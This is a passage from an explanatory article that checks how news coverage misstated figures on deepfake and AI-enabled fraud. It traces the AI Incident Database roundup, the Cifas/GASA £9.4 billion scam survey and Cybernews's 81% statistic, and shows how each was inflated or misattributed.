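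The British figure has a much weaker connection to deepfakes. The Guardian presented it as fraud losses in the months to November 2025. It almost certainly comes from *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025), a 5 November press release from Cifas, a British fraud prevention organisation. The release announced *State of Scams in the United Kingdom* (2025), a report by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit that campaigns against online scams.

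The polling company Opinium asked 2,000 adults about scams, and 20% said that someone had taken money from them in the previous 12 months. The average loss was £878.60. A fifth of about 53.5 million adults, at £878.60 each, comes to £9.4 billion, so the researchers seem to have scaled up the survey's answers to the whole adult population.

Opinium did the survey between 26 February and 10 March 2025, so the 12 months ended that spring. The estimate can't include losses from the summer or autumn of 2025. Cifas published the result in November, which may explain how the losses came to be linked to that month.

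The estimate also does not separate AI fraud from other fraud. Shopping scams, such as paying for goods that never arrive, were the most common type and affected 45% of victims. AI appears in the press release only in a comment by Gunnar Koren of the software company Tietoevry Banking, who mentions "AI-driven tactics" among the methods of professional fraudsters.

The survey would be odd evidence of growth, because its previous estimate was higher. Cifas' *Scammers stole £11.4 billion from UK people in last 12 months* (2024) reported a rise of £4 billion on the year before. The apparent fall of £2 billion in 2025 isn't reliable, because the researchers changed their method that year and excluded the top 2–5% of reported losses.

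### How later versions changed the findings

TechCentral.ie covered the analysis on 9 February in *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026), which credits the news site Business AM. PaymentsJournal, a trade publication, wrote about the investment scams. The website Creati.ai published *Deepfake Fraud Reaches Industrial Scale* (2026) on the same day as the Guardian's article, and Breitbart repeated the Guardian's account. Steven Tallant, the chief executive of the contract software company Videosign, used the findings in an opinion piece, *The era of ‘seeing is believing’ is over*, which warned that deepfake fraud threatens businesses of every size.

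| Original statement | Restatement | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 108 new incidents of all kinds | "More than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" (PaymentsJournal) | Every incident became a deepfake |
| Impersonation for profit is the largest thread | Investment scams are the "fastest-growing use case" (PaymentsJournal) | Size became growth |
| An editor's roundup of new records | A "study" (TechCentral.ie) | An essay gained the status of research |
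| £9.4 billion lost to all scams | £9.4 billion lost to "AI fraud" (TechCentral.ie) | All fraud became AI fraud |
| An "industrial fraud stack" | Fraud on "an industrial scale", according to a report (Tallant) | The Guardian's phrase became the report's |
| A post by the AI Incident Database | Research led by the company Sumsub (*Deepfake Fraud Reaches Industrial Scale*) | The database disappeared |
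| A payment of nearly $500,000 in Singapore | A $25 million transfer (*Deepfake Fraud Reaches Industrial Scale*) | A different case, about 50 times as large |

The incident titles alone rule out the claim of more than a hundred deepfakes. At least 44 of the 108 clearly describe something else, such as a robotaxi that ran over a cat, a clarinet that a school's surveillance system mistook for a gun, and two textbooks with doubtful citations. That leaves at most 64 deepfakes, including political fakes and sexual images. Only 24 of the 108 incidents were impersonation for profit, so a PaymentsJournal reader could think there were more than four times as many of these cases as there were. The article does say that "many" of the incidents were aimed at defrauding people, which makes it slightly less misleading.

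Its claim about growth has no basis in the roundup, which only ranks fraud first within a single batch.

TechCentral.ie made a smaller change by calling the post a study. Creati.ai's article had already used that word for what it took to be Sumsub's research. But the word suggests stated rules for sorting cases, which the post doesn't have.

The change to the British losses is the most serious error, because the result looks like a direct measurement of AI fraud. TechCentral.ie reported that British consumers lost £9.4 billion to AI fraud in the first nine months of 2025, about 2,500 times the Home Office's figure of £3.74 million for the same period. The official figure is certainly too low, but nothing in the survey suggests that the true figure is close to £9.4 billion.

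Tallant made two smaller changes. He cited the 108 incidents in an article about deepfake fraud without separating out the chatbot errors and car accidents. He also called the incidents "issues", the database's term for reports that don't qualify as incidents. He added that the number was probably the tip of the iceberg. That is a reasonable guess about unreported incidents, but most of the 108 aren't deepfake fraud.

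Creati.ai's article changed the analysis the most. It credits the research to a report by Sumsub, an identity verification company, and describes the Guardian's work as corroboration. It doesn't name the database, although it uses the phrase "impersonation for profit" and includes two examples that are recognisably Atherton's: the premier of Western Australia and fake doctors selling skin creams.

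The article also reports a tenfold annual rise in deepfakes detected in financial technology, and describes "injection attacks", in which fraudsters feed artificial footage into an identity check instead of using the camera. As with Signicat's figures, a rise in attacks on companies' software isn't evidence that scams aimed at the public are rising.

The $25 million transfer seems to be the fraud against the engineering company Arup, which became public in 2024. The article calls it recent and attributes the account to the Guardian. The Arup and Singapore cases both involved a finance employee and a video call full of fake colleagues, which may be why the two were confused.

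### Cybernews and the 81% of AI fraud cases

The technology news site Cybernews analyzed the database separately from the roundup. Its researchers examined every incident recorded for 2025 and grouped them by type, according to TechRound. They also noted which AI tools the records named, according to Voice&Data. They counted 346 incidents, of which 179 involved deepfakes, 132 involved fraud, and 107 involved both.

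The widely repeated 81% is 107 divided by 132. The same counts give two other percentages, which answer different questions.

| Question | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many recorded AI frauds used deepfakes? | 107 of 132 | 81% |
| How many recorded deepfake incidents were frauds? | 107 of 179 | 60% |
| How many of all recorded incidents were deepfake frauds? | 107 of 346 | 31% |

The last percentage is closest to the recount of the February batch, in which 22% of incidents were impersonation for profit. It is higher partly because Cybernews looked at a different period, and the database added unusually many impersonation scams in early 2025. The researchers may also have used a broader definition. Neither outlet explains how the researchers decided that a case was fraud, or what they did when a source only suspected a deepfake.

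Even with perfect definitions, 81% would only be a share of the cases in the database. It can't be applied to AI fraud in general, because victims and journalists notice a fake celebrity more easily than messages written by a chatbot.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 AI frauds in a year, of which 300 use deepfakes and 700 use only AI-written text. If the database records 10% of the deepfake frauds and 1% of the text frauds, it will contain 30 deepfake frauds and 7 text frauds. Deepfakes would then make up 81% of the recorded cases but only 30% of all the frauds.

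TechRound tells readers that the database relies on reported cases and that the real scale is probably larger. That warning is fair for the total of 346, but it doesn't cover the percentage, which could be far too high even though the number of cases is far too low.

Later coverage left out the warning and the counts. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes* names Cybernews and the database but doesn't say that the percentage is 107 of 132 records, or that those records come from around the world. It also calls deepfakes the most common tool in AI-assisted financial fraud.

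The figures for individual AI tools have a similar weakness. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 2025 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, but most records named no tool. People who complain about a chatbot usually know which one they used, while the tools behind a deepfake scam usually remain unknown. The figures are therefore poor evidence of which tools fraudsters prefer.

### The limits that TIME printed

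Harry Booth had reported on the database in TIME on 19 January, 18 days before the Guardian's article, and had included its limitations. In his second paragraph, Booth explained that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people submit only some of the incidents covered to the database. He quoted Atherton, who called the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Atherton also told him that news was still one of the best public sources.

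Booth also mentioned that news reports are noisy and that Mylius's method had not been fully validated. On the tracker's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly warns of sampling bias and asks readers to treat any trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them.

The TIME article contains dramatic numbers, including an eightfold rise in malicious use, but Booth usually describes them as changes in *reports* of incidents, which is what the database can measure. However, he dated the Reuters investigation of Meta's scam adverts to 2024, a year too early.

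The material may explain some of the difference between TIME's coverage and what followed. Booth was writing about what the numbers showed, so their limits were part of his subject, whereas the February roundup didn't discuss them until its last paragraph.

### The database's comment in May 2026

In his next roundup, on 5 May 2026, Atherton wrote that the previous post had emphasised deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model. He said Down's article "on industrialized deepfake fraud" had later taken up this analysis, and that the pattern was still visible in the new batch.

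Atherton's comment confirms that the roundup was a source for the Guardian's article. He didn't discuss the added figures or correct the premier's name. His word "industrialized" is closer to his original argument about how the fraud works than to the headline about its scale, though he didn't point out the difference.

He was more careful about what his numbers meant. He wrote that deepfake scams remain "prominent in reporting and are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends", so he was attributing their prominence in the database directly to news coverage. He also moved up his warning that the records are a snapshot of public reporting, placing it in the first paragraph. If articles about deepfake fraud lead other journalists to look for local cases, the Guardian's coverage could have added to later counts.
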